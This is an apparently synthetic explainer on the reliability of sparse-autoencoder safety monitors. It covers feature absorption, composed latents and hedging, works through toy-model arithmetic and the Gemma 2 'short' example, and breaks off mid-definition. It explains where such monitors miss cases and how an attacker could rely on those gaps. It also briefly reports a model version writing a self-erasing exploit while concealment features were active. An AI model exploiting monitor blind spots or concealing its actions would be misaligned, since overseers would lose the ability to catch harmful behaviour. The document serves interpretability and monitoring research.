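# Reliability of dictionary-based monitors for concepts that appear only in combination

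## What a dictionary-based monitor reads, and what it means for a concept to appear only in combination

A dictionary-based monitor is a safety tool that checks the numbers a language model computes between input and output. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or dictionary, rewrites those numbers as a short list of active units. Researchers can often name a unit after looking at the texts that activate it, and the monitor can then raise an alarm when units with worrying names are active. In the April 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes units for concealment and strategic manipulation activating while an earlier version of the model wrote an exploit that would erase itself after running.

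Some properties that matter for safety never appear alone. A harmful purpose, for example, is always a purpose for something, such as a chemical, a program or a person. A dictionary may have a unit for the chemical but none that responds reliably to the purpose, so a monitor for the purpose would miss cases it should flag. The cause of such misses could be the method itself, or the size, sparsity and training of the dictionaries built so far.

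### Activations, features and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a vector for each token, called the activation, which is often a few thousand numbers long. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a single number often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts.

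Researchers therefore look for features, meaning properties that the model itself represents, and assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In symbols,

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m$$

where $x$ is the activation, $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. For a sentence about a cat asleep on a piano, the values for "cat", "piano" and "sleep" would be positive and nearly all the others zero. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation: many concepts fit it, and researchers have also found some that do not lie along any single direction.

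The number of features $m$ is probably much larger than the number of dimensions $d$, a condition that researchers call superposition. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular, and a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use this to separate two claims that people often run together. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum like the one above. Linear accessibility means that someone can also get $z_i$ back with a fixed vector $b_i$, by taking the inner product

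$$b_i \cdot x = \sum_j z_j \,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

Every active feature $j$ leaks into this reading unless $b_i$ is close to perpendicular to $a_j$. When at most $k$ features are active at once, a non-linear method can recover all of them from a number of dimensions that grows in proportion to $k \log(m/k)$. Garg and colleagues prove that linear readings need a number that grows almost as fast as $k^2$. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a million features with 100 active. Ignoring constant factors, a non-linear method needs about 920 dimensions and linear readings need about 20,000, while a typical activation has 4,096.

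According to Garg and colleagues, adding a threshold to the linear reading hardly helps. This matters for dictionaries because an SAE's encoder is essentially a set of linear readings with thresholds. However, the bound is about reading every feature accurately on every sparse input, so a model could satisfy it and still keep one important feature easy to read.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

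An SAE estimates, from the activation alone, which few directions were added together to produce it. Its units are called latents. A latent may not match any of the model's own features, so "latent" and "feature" are not interchangeable.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet with what was then the standard recipe. The encoder computes the value of latent $i$ as

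$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ is a vector of learned weights, $b_i$ is now a learned number (the bias), and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The latent fires when $f_i(x)$ is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that fired:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $n$ is the width of the dictionary, $d_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds, and $c$ is a constant vector. Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make the following loss small, averaged over a large sample of activations:

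$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert \,\Big]$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes latent activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ in that term, training could shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen every $d_i$ to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't optimize it directly. Later designs control sparsity in other ways: TopK dictionaries keep only the $k$ largest latents on each token, and JumpReLU dictionaries learn a minimum activation level for each latent.

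Templeton and colleagues built dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The average number of latents that fired on a token (the L0) was below 300, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. A monitor that reads only latents misses the rest, which can be up to 35%. A dictionary can also hold less than its number of latents suggests, since about 65% of the latents in the largest one never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

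The training loss has no term for human concepts, so training settles on whatever set of latents reconstructs the activations well using few active latents. That set can include a latent for a whole combination, such as "blue square" (a composed latent), or a general latent that does not activate where a more specific one already carries its direction (feature absorption).

### Four monitors, from one latent to the whole activation

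The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the value of one latent exceeds a threshold $t$. With the ReLU encoder above and $t$ at zero or higher, $f_i(x) > t$ holds exactly when $w_i \cdot x > t - b_i$, so a single-latent monitor is a linear classifier on the raw activation. It differs from other linear classifiers in that the SAE's training found its direction without anyone specifying the concept. A person can pick the latent by its description, so in principle this monitor needs no labelled examples.

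A somewhat larger monitor takes a handful of latents and trains a classifier, usually logistic regression, on labeled examples to weight them. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, work done at OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing (2025) also use the labels to choose the latents. They average each latent separately over the positive and negative examples and keep those with the largest difference. They got their best results with 1,000 latents, far more than a handful, from a dictionary of about 512,000.

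The classifier can also take every latent as input. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues did this for prompts about bioweapons in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. Both this monitor and the one on a handful of latents are SAE probes. The last monitor, the linear probe, is a classifier trained directly on the activation, without the dictionary. It is the usual supervised baseline, and running it adds almost no compute because the model has already computed the activations.

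A prompt has many tokens, so each monitor also needs a rule for combining latent values across them. A common rule is to take the highest value each latent reaches anywhere in the text. This lets a classifier combine a latent that fired on the name of a substance with another that fired ten words later, but it discards the information about which words belonged together.

People want the smaller monitors partly because they can read them. Bricken and colleagues show a small decision tree that combines three latents: one for dangerous pathogens, one for turning something into an aerosol, and one for keeping a pathogen viable. Anyone can see what the tree checks, but such trees scored below logistic regression. Reading the latents also revealed a flaw in the researchers' data. The classifier had learned to treat instructions about academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness, and adding such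 instructions to harmful prompts also caused the classifier on raw activations to misclassify them.

The other attraction of a dictionary-based monitor is that it doesn't need labelled attacks. Tillman and Mossing had 2,610 passages that experts labelled by hand, but nobody has a similar collection for an attack that has not happened yet. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition". Someone replying in the same thread doubted that such data would often be lacking in practice, since people willing to invest in interpretability could create it instead. That objection seems fair for known kinds of misuse but weaker for unknown ones.

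In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected sparse probes to cope better with unfamiliar inputs, because a probe on a few meaningful latents would be less able to fit accidental patterns than a probe on the whole activation. The discussion under their post includes the objection that the latents are computed from the activation and lose some of its information, so an SAE probe starts at a disadvantage. This objection is not quite decisive. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that under superposition the boundary between two classes can be curved in activation space, in which case a good non-linear transformation could make a concept easier to read even though it adds no information.

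*Beyond SAEs* (2026) follows common practice in scoring dictionaries on the one or five most discriminative latents for each of 113 yes-or-no tasks. Finding those latents requires labels, so someone who chooses a latent from its description alone can expect to do worse than the published one-latent scores, or at best equally well.

### Recall, precision and AUC

Suppose a monitor sees 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, with these results:

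| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 90 | 9,810 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the monitor catches, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 60 out of 150, or 40%. Both depend on the threshold. AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

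If the monitor in the table outputs only "on" or "off", its AUC is about 0.80, which looks good even though the monitor misses four in ten harmful requests. Overall recall can also mislead. For example, the 100 harmful requests might cover ten substances, with ten requests for each. A monitor that misses four requests about each substance has 60% recall, and so does one that misses every request about four of the substances, but an attacker can rely on the second monitor to miss requests about those four. For attributes that appear only in combination, recall is not very informative until it is broken down by entity.

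A latent's name is better evidence of precision than of recall. People usually name a latent after looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly, and that sample leaves out texts that contain the concept but don't make the latent fire. Templeton and colleagues checked that the named concept was present when a latent fired strongly, but they reported that it was harder to measure how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present.

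### Three meanings of "only in combination"

The phrase covers three situations, and a dictionary could handle one of them well and another badly.

Sometimes the entity implies the attribute. Any text about Albert Einstein is about a physicist, so a missing "physicist" latent may do little harm here, because anyone who knows who Einstein was can infer the attribute from the Einstein latent. A long enough list of entity latents could replace the general one, at least for entities on the list.

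A contextual attribute, by contrast, can't be identified from any single entity. Someone can have a harmful purpose for an ordinary cleaning chemical, but most people who mention the chemical want to clean something. An alarm on the chemical's latent would therefore produce mostly false positives, so the monitor has to detect the purpose itself. Smith and colleagues illustrate this by taking a harmful request and putting a question before it about how many words the text contains. The added question makes the request harmless, even though all the dangerous wording remains.

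The third situation is a new pairing, where two familiar concepts appear together for the first time. Barin-Pacela and colleagues set this up with three concepts. The training data pair the first with the second and the second with the third, and the test pairs the first with the third. The important factor here is distribution shift, the difference between the data used to build the monitor and the inputs it later receives. A single attack can involve both a contextual attribute and a new pairing, for instance when someone finds a harmful use for a chemical that nobody had misused before.

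### When separation is impossible

One case is hopeless for any dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, observe that if two features always occur together in the training data, training cannot disentangle them. The simplest version takes one line of algebra. If features 1 and 2 always appear with the same strength $s$, their contribution to every activation is

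$$s\,a_1 + s\,a_2 = s\,(a_1 + a_2)$$

and any other pair of directions with the same sum fits the data equally well. The cheapest solution is a single latent for the sum. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are perpendicular and of equal length, a latent that reads along their sum and gives 1 for the pair gives 0.5 for either part alone, before any bias. No threshold on it can catch the harmful purpose in new company without also going off for the chemical by itself.

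The limit comes from the dictionary's training data. Both directions are still present in the model's activations, and a linear probe could find the purpose direction if its labelled examples included the purpose without that chemical. If the two always appeared together in those examples as well, the labels would not help.

Most attributes are in a better position. Peng and colleagues illustrate why with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until a tree appears on its own, and then the speaker needs a clumsy phrase like "sidewalktree without sidewalk". Their formal condition is that, for every pair of features, whenever one is active the other has at least some fixed chance of being absent. A harmful purpose that appears with hundreds of different substances can in principle meet this condition for each substance, because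 the substances vary, even though the purpose never appears without one.

An implied attribute breaks the condition in one direction, since "physicist" is never absent when "Einstein" is present. Peng and colleagues prove a version of their result for this case, also assuming that the data cover the possible strengths of both features well. A large enough dictionary then has latents that fire, to a close approximation, when the general feature is active, and other latents that do the same for each specific feature, although their exact directions are no longer unique.

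These guarantees apply only to dictionaries with a suitable sparsity and a loss close to the lowest possible for their width, and only to features that are common enough. In the basic version, a feature's frequency has to exceed, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all the features too rare to fit in the dictionary. Harmful purposes are rare in ordinary text, so the guarantee could fail to cover the attributes a safety monitor needs if the dictionary is a general-purpose one. One way to make a rare concept more common is to add related text to the training data, as Bricken and colleagues did with biology text before testing their dictionaries on bioweapons prompts.

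## Four known features: how training for sparsity makes a latent skip cases

Nobody has a complete list of the features inside a real language model, so it is hard to show that a dictionary has missed one. Toy experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose the feature directions themselves. They add these directions together to make artificial activations, train an SAE on those, and compare its latents with the original directions. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) needed only four features to produce a latent that skips a fifth of its cases.

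### A feature that appears only with another

Chanin and colleagues gave the four features perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, so there was no superposition. Feature 0 was present in 25% of activations, and features 1, 2 and 3 were each present in 5%. Every feature had a strength of exactly 1 when present. The dictionary had four latents, enough for every feature. When the features occurred independently, training recovered all four perfectly, with one latent for each.

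The researchers then made feature 1 occur only in activations that also contained feature 0, while keeping it in 5% of all activations. Feature 0 could stand for "this word starts with S", for example, and feature 1 for the word "short". The latents for features 2 and 3 still tracked only their own features. Latent 0 still added the direction of feature 0 to the reconstruction, but it now fired only when feature 0 appeared without feature 1. Latent 1 fired whenever feature 1 was present, and it added the directions of both features.

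The table compares this absorbing solution with the one a person would want, in which each latent tracks one feature. It assumes that every decoder direction has length 1.

| Input | Share of inputs | Separate: latent 0 | Separate: latent 1 | Absorbing: latent 0 | Absorbing: latent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 0 alone | 20% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Features 0 and 1 | 5% | 1 | 1 | 0 | √2 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

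### Why the training loss favours the gap

Both solutions reconstruct every activation exactly, so only the sparsity penalty separates them. With separate latents, the expected sum of latent values (the L1) is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.30$$

In the absorbing solution, latent 1 has the decoder direction $(a_0 + a_1)/\sqrt{2}$ and must fire at $\sqrt{2}$ to rebuild the pair. The expected L1 is

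$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.27$$

The reduction is only about 10%, but reconstruction is just as good, so the absorbing solution has the lower loss for any positive penalty strength $\lambda$. Weakening the penalty reduces the incentive to absorb but doesn't reverse it. Chanin and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of just 0.00003.

Training can also get from one solution to the other gradually. Let $\delta$ be the amount of feature 0 that latent 1 supplies, from 0 (separate) to 1 (full absorption), while latent 0 supplies the remaining $1-\delta$. The expected L1 is then

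$$C(\delta) = 0.20 + 0.05\left[(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right]$$

This falls all the way from 0.30 to 0.27, so there is no barrier in between. Chanin and colleagues prove this in general. If the two features occur together with probability $p_{11}$ and feature 0 occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$, the sparsity penalty is $p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$, which falls as $\delta$ rises whenever $p_{11}$ is above zero. Their proof does not fix the decoder lengths, so the penalty at full absorption is 0.25 in this example, but the conclusion is the same.

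The proof compares dictionaries along a single path, so it does not rule out a better solution elsewhere. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet. One condition is that no latent fires only when another latent is active. Separate latents break this condition because latent 1 would fire only alongside latent 0, while the absorbing latents meet it because they never fire together. Dorrell also shows that fixing the decoder lengths at 1 and including them in the penalty, as in the standard loss, lead to the same solutions up to scaling, so 0.27 holds for both. However, the theory lets latents take whatever values are ideal, while a real encoder has to compute them from the activation.

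*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) shows that if a general concept is present exactly when one of its sub-concepts is, some partial minima of the loss, where training can settle, have absorbing patterns. In the paper's example, one latent is for Border Collies and a second covers the remaining dog breeds.

Absorption can also occur in dictionaries trained without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained one on 12 features, allowing an average of two active latents per input, and the general latent again did not fire where the specific one did. This is unsurprising given the feature frequencies they chose. An average input contained 2.14 features, which is over the limit, and absorption reduces the number of latents needed to 1.90. It would be useful to know whether absorption still occurs with a slightly looser limit.

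### What a monitor loses, and what a trained classifier can recover

Feature 0 is present in 25% of inputs, and a monitor that reads only latent 0 catches it in 20%, a recall of 80%. The monitor catches every case in which feature 0 is alone and none in which feature 1 accompanies it. Its precision is 100%, and the latent's strongest activations are all good examples of feature 0, so naming the latent from those activations, as is usual, would not reveal the gap.

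The information is still in the dictionary, however. With $f_0$ and $f_1$ as the values of the two latents, the strength of feature 0 is exactly

$$z_0 = f_0 + \frac{f_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Even the plain sum $f_0 + f_1$ works as a detector, because it is 1 or 1.41 when feature 0 is present and 0 otherwise. Absorption therefore causes the single-latent monitor to miss cases, but not necessarily an SAE probe, which can learn to add the two latents.

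The probe on the latents needs labelled examples of the pair. If its examples contain feature 0 only on its own, nothing in training will push it to put weight on latent 1, and it will miss the same cases as the single latent. In this toy setting, a linear probe trained on the activations from the same incomplete examples would learn to read along $a_0$, and since $a_0 \cdot (a_0 + a_1) = 1$, it would still catch the pair. So the dictionary can make it harder to generalize to an unseen combination even when the dictionary has lost no information.

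The arithmetic also suggests that an attribute can lose its general latent if it never appears alone. Suppose many entities imply the attribute, and the dictionary is wide enough to give each entity its own latent. Each entity's latent can then absorb the attribute for the same gain in sparsity, and if they all absorb it fully, the general latent never fires. Someone searching the dictionary by name would find all the entities but no latent for the attribute. In a smaller dictionary, only the more common entities would have latents, and the general latent could still fire for the rest.

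### Colours and shapes

A harmful purpose does not quite fit this pattern, since neither the purpose nor the chemical implies the other. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives a closer example, in which every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary can represent these inputs with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and two of them fire on every input. It can also use nine composed latents, such as "blue square", and only one fires on every input.

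If the features are perpendicular and of strength 1, the sparsity penalty per input is $1 + 1 = 2$ with the six part-latents and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ with the nine composed latents. This is a larger proportional reduction than in the first example, and it doesn't require any correlation between colour and shape. However, composed latents need a wider dictionary. With 100 substances and 20 purposes, they need a width of 2,000, compared with 120 for part-latents.

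For a monitor looking for "blue", the composed dictionary is worse than the absorbing one. The best single latent, say "blue square", catches a third of the blue inputs if all the shapes are equally common. Adding the three blue latents together catches all of them, but only for pairs that were in the training data. To fire on blue squares and stay silent on other blue things, the "blue square" encoder has to read both directions and subtract a threshold. One version that reconstructs the pair exactly is

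$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sqrt{2}\,(a_{\text{blue}} + a_{\text{square}}) \cdot x - \sqrt{2}\right)$$

This equals $\sqrt{2}$ for a blue square and 0 for a blue triangle. If blue triangles never occurred in training, they have no latent of their own, and a blue triangle activates none of the composed latents. A dictionary with one latent per part would still flag both "blue" and "triangle".

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training actually produces composed latents in the smallest possible case, with two sets of two features. Each input contained one feature from each set, and all four pairs were equally common. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, storing the two features in each set as opposite directions. The researchers then trained SAEs on its activations, using five learning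 rates and five penalty strengths.

In the first experiment, both features in an input had the same strength. The SAEs strongly tended to learn directions that represent pairs, halfway between the true features. When the two strengths varied independently, almost all the SAEs learned clean composed pairs. A few runs with a high learning rate and a weak penalty found individual features, but other runs with the same settings reached a lower loss with composed ones. The researcher Demian Till had proposed an extra penalty on similar decoder directions as a remedy, but it made no difference.

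Commenters on the post fairly objected that the activations in the first dataset lie entirely along the directions of the pairs, so nothing in the data marks the original features as the true ones. Evan Anders, the lead author, agreed that the SAE there "isn't really learning 'composed features'". The second dataset is more informative, although the penalty is lower for the diagonal directions there as well. If the two strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the penalty averages 1 for the original features and about 0.94 for the diagonal ones.

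In another variant, 75% of the inputs contained only one feature, and SAEs found the original features more often but still not reliably. Assuming that the network stores the features in the same way, the loss for this mix is about 0.63 with the original features and 0.77 with the diagonal ones. The loss should therefore favour the original features, which suggests that the remaining failures occur because training settles on a worse solution. Till noticed something similar in the first experiment, where many of the SAEs had not reached the best solution.

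Two features per set is also an unusually bad case because there are as many pairs as individual features. With $n$ features in each set, there are $n^2$ pairs but only $2n$ features, so as $n$ grows, each pair becomes rare compared with the features in it. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the original features as this happens, except perhaps where two particular features nearly always occur together. If so, a monitor would be more likely to fail on common combinations than on rare ones.

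### When strengths vary or the features sometimes separate

In the four-feature experiment, every feature had a fixed strength, and feature 1 never appeared without feature 0. Both conditions are unrealistic, and Chanin and colleagues relaxed each in turn.

They first let the strength of feature 0 vary by around 0.1 either side of 1. The general latent then often fired on the pair, but weakly, which they call partial absorption:

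| Strength of feature 0 | Strength of feature 1 | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These values match the formula above with $\delta = 0.78$. The specific latent always adds 0.78 of feature 0, and the general latent makes up any shortfall: 0.22 when the true strength is 1.00, and 0.12 when it is 0.90. At 0.75 there is no shortfall, so the general latent does not activate.

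How many pairs a single-latent monitor catches now depends heavily on its threshold. A threshold just above zero catches most of the pairs in the table, but a threshold of 0.5, which would seem safe for a latent that normally fires at 1, misses all of them. A JumpReLU dictionary could make this worse, because its learned minimum level may set weak values to zero before they reach the monitor.

Peng and colleagues proved that a large enough dictionary keeps latents for a general feature, but they had to assume that the data cover the feature's possible strengths well. Partial absorption also helps to explain why they needed this assumption. If feature 0 often appeared weakly beside feature 1, a fixed contribution of 0.78 would often be too large, and training would lower $\delta$ to reduce the reconstruction error.

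In the next variant, feature 0 accompanied feature 1 only 95% of the time. The general latent fired at 0.67 on the pair, compared with 1.00 when feature 0 was alone, a $\delta$ of about 0.33. Absorption now causes a reconstruction error whenever feature 1 appears alone, because the specific latent wrongly adds some of feature 0. The extent of absorption therefore depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty. In similar runs with a penalty four times as strong, the general latent did not fire on the pair at all.

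This is encouraging for contextual attributes, since entities usually appear without them much more often than one time in 20. The exceptions are entities that people rarely mention without the attribute. For instance, most text about a nerve agent treats it as a weapon, so the nerve agent's latent could absorb part of a general "weapon" feature.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption requires a latent whose encoder and decoder directions differ. In the fully absorbing solution, latent 0 has encoder direction $a_0 - a_1$, so feature 1 switches it off, but it adds only $a_0$ to the reconstruction. Tied weights rule this out by making each latent's encoder and decoder directions the same.

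In the four-feature setting, tying the weights removes absorption, and the dictionary recovers every feature. The same holds with ten features in nine dimensions, although the reconstruction is no longer perfect. Tied weights also help when a dictionary has more latents than features. Given eight latents for four independent features, an ordinary SAE may use an extra latent for a pair of features, while a tied SAE keeps one latent per feature and leaves the rest unused.

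The remedy works less well outside these settings. Tied dictionaries trained on the language model Gemma 2 still showed gaps resembling absorption. A likely reason is that a real dictionary has fewer latents than the model has features, and tying the weights does not prevent the resulting errors.

### Too few latents: feature hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies dictionaries with room for only one of two related features. The one available latent mixes the two features, when ideally it would track only one. This time the cause is the reconstruction error.

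Take features 0 and 1 with the same frequencies as before, but only one latent, with tied weights and a direction at an angle $\theta$ from feature 0 towards feature 1. Leaving out the sparsity penalty, the expected squared error is

$$E(\theta) = 0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A latent that tracks feature 0 alone ($\theta = 0$) has an error of 0.050. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when $\theta$ is about 13 degrees. At that angle the latent contains roughly a quarter as much of feature 1 as of feature 0, and Chanin and colleagues measured about the same ratio in a trained single-latent SAE. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because feature 1 never appears without feature 0, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire more often.

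The experiments also included looser relationships between the two features. When the features were independent, the latent tracked feature 0 alone. When they were positively correlated but could each occur alone, the latent mixed them under a weak sparsity penalty and separated them under a strong one. When they were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty did not remove it. With two latents instead of one, the SAE learned both correlated features correctly, whether the correlation was positive or negative.

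With absorption, a classifier can still recover the general feature by adding up the latents that together carry it. Hedging is a different problem for a monitor because one of the features has no latent of its own. If that feature is a rare harmful purpose, it will only slightly shift the latents of the substances and programs it usually accompanies, and a person will have no latent to find and name. Negative mixing may be worse. A latent that contains a negative amount of a feature activates less when that feature is present, so the monitor would be least sensitive to pairs that rarely occurred together in training.

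Widening a dictionary makes absorption worse but reduces hedging. To measure hedging in Gemma 2, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to an existing dictionary, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. This movement fell sharply with width but had not reached zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tried.

A dictionary can also mix features when it has enough latents but lets too few of them fire. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used five features, with two present on average, and made one of them positively correlated with the other four. At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features perfectly. At an L0 of 1.8, it mixed the first feature into the latents for the other four, even though training started from the correct solution. When the correlation was negative, the latents instead contained a negative component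 of the first feature, as if a latent for French poetry contained a negative component of Harry Potter.

Common quality checks would not reveal the mistake. In a larger test with 50 features and an average of 11 present, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited the L0 to 5. The trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary built from the true features had an error of 4.88, so anyone choosing between them by reconstruction at a given sparsity would reject the correct one. The researchers think most dictionaries in common use have too low an L0. This error is fixable in principle, since the right L0 removed it in their toy models. The gap from strict absorption is harder to fix, because under an L1 penalty it persists however weak the penalty is.

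### Trained dictionaries that never reach the optimum

These explanations mostly concern the lowest-loss solutions, which training may not find. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested whether it does, using 256 features in 64 dimensions, with an average of four to eight features present per input. In most settings, some features could appear only with a partner. Theory for the two-feature case predicts that the best dictionary merges such partners into one latent.

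None of the 200 trained dictionaries recovered the full set of features, and none merged a pair. They reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but with latents that did not closely resemble any feature. Across the settings, the typical cosine similarity between a feature and its best-matching latent was between 0.47 and 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match. Training twice as long in one setting made almost no difference, nor did a more common training method, which Plascencia applied in another 3,300 runs. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 latents helped most, but it only raised the share of well-matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%.

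A single-latent monitor would do badly on such a dictionary, though not because of absorption. But these dictionaries are a poor guide to the ones people use as monitors. They used the original ReLU design with an L1 penalty, and 23% to 48% of their latents fired on an average input, compared with at most about 0.03% in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

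## "Starts with S" and the word "short": a missing activation in Gemma 2

The toy models show what training for sparsity can do, but a monitor would use a dictionary trained on a real language model. Chanin and colleagues therefore also tested such dictionaries on the first letter of a word, a property that a few lines of code can label without error across the whole vocabulary. Since the labels are known to be correct, a latent for "starts with S" has missed a case if it doesn't fire on a word that starts with S.

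The researchers used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU dictionaries that Google DeepMind trained on it. Each prompt gave the first letters of a few words, such as T for "tartan" and M for "mirth", and then asked for the first letter of another word, a task Gemma 2 usually gets right. They recorded the activation at that last word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and compared the probes with latents on the other 20%.

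For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. One or two latents usually stood out clearly, and using a sparse classifier to pick them gave nearly identical results. The choice relied on labels, which a person picking latents by description would not have.

### A latent for S that does not fire on "short"

One Gemma Scope dictionary reads layer 3, has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one score:

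$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A score of 0.81 could mean that both are 81%, or that precision is perfect and recall is only 68%.

On a prompt with several S words, latent 6510 fired on all of them except "short". The probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it, so the activation contains the information that the word starts with S. A different latent, 1085, fired instead, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants. Anyone naming it from its top examples would call it a latent for that word, with no mention of the letter S.

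Latent 1085 nevertheless supplies the missing letter. Latent $i$ adds $f_i d_i$ to the reconstruction, so its contribution along the probe's direction $p$ is

$$f_i \,(d_i \cdot p)$$

When $d_i$ and $p$ both have length 1, their dot product is their cosine similarity. This similarity is 0.12 for latent 1085, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510, so the value for latent 6510 must be around 0.6. However, latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on the other S words. If latent 6510 normally fires at 1, the two contributions are $1 \times 0.6$ and $5 \times 0.12$, which are equal.

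### What the two ablations establish

Similar contributions don't prove that the model uses either of them. Chanin and colleagues tested this with an ablation, setting one latent to zero and measuring how the model's output changed. They added back the dictionary's reconstruction error, so zeroing a latent subtracted only its contribution from the activation. They scored the output as the model's logit (raw score) for the correct letter minus the mean logit of the other 25 letters.

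Zeroing latent 1085 on "short" lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. A drop of 6 cuts the odds of the right letter over a typical wrong one by a factor of about 400. The model clearly relies on something that latent 1085 contributes, but that could be the word's identity rather than the S direction in particular.

The second ablation distinguishes between these two explanations. The researchers removed the component along the probe's direction from latent 1085's contribution and ablated only the remainder. Because the cosine is 0.12, the remainder has more than 99% of the original length, yet ablating it had no significant effect. The model's answer therefore depended on the small component that points towards S.

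Together, the ablations show that Gemma 2 uses the S direction to spell "short", and that this dictionary assigns the direction to latent 1085. They don't show that the model handles "short" in an unusual way. The probe can read the S direction from the activation. The exception comes from the dictionary, because its training penalizes firing two latents more than firing one. Someone explaining the model's spelling from the dictionary's latents could wrongly conclude that the model has a separate mechanism for this word.

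### Precision and recall across Gemma Scope

The "short" case comes from one dictionary, so Chanin and colleagues also surveyed the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents across the model's 26 layers. None matched the linear probe.

The kind of error depended strongly on L0. Dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, and those with a high L0 tended to have the reverse. In the toy models, a higher L0 fixed mixed latents, but here it seems to replace missed cases with false alarms. False alarms are easier to deal with after training, because a higher threshold can remove some of them, while no threshold can catch a case in which the latent's value is zero.

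F1 was highest on average at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best L0 varied widely between letters. For a rare letter such as Z, the lowest L0 gave the best F1, while other letters did best at around 30 to 50. A dictionary has only one L0 for everything it represents, so a setting that suits a common concept may not suit a rare one.

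The researchers also tried to change the model's answer by setting the latent for the true letter to zero and raising the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual level. This often worked in the best dictionaries, but the average combined words whose answers changed completely with words whose answers did not change at all. One would expect this if the main latent doesn't carry the letter for every word, although the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

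### How the absorption rate counts cases

A missed word is not necessarily an absorbed one. The concept may simply have split into latents that are easy to find. In one layer 0 dictionary, for example, latent 7112 fires on words with a lower-case "l" and latent 7657 on words with a capital "L". A monitor that reads both loses little. Chanin and colleagues wanted a measure that would leave out such cases, and they defined the absorption rate as follows:

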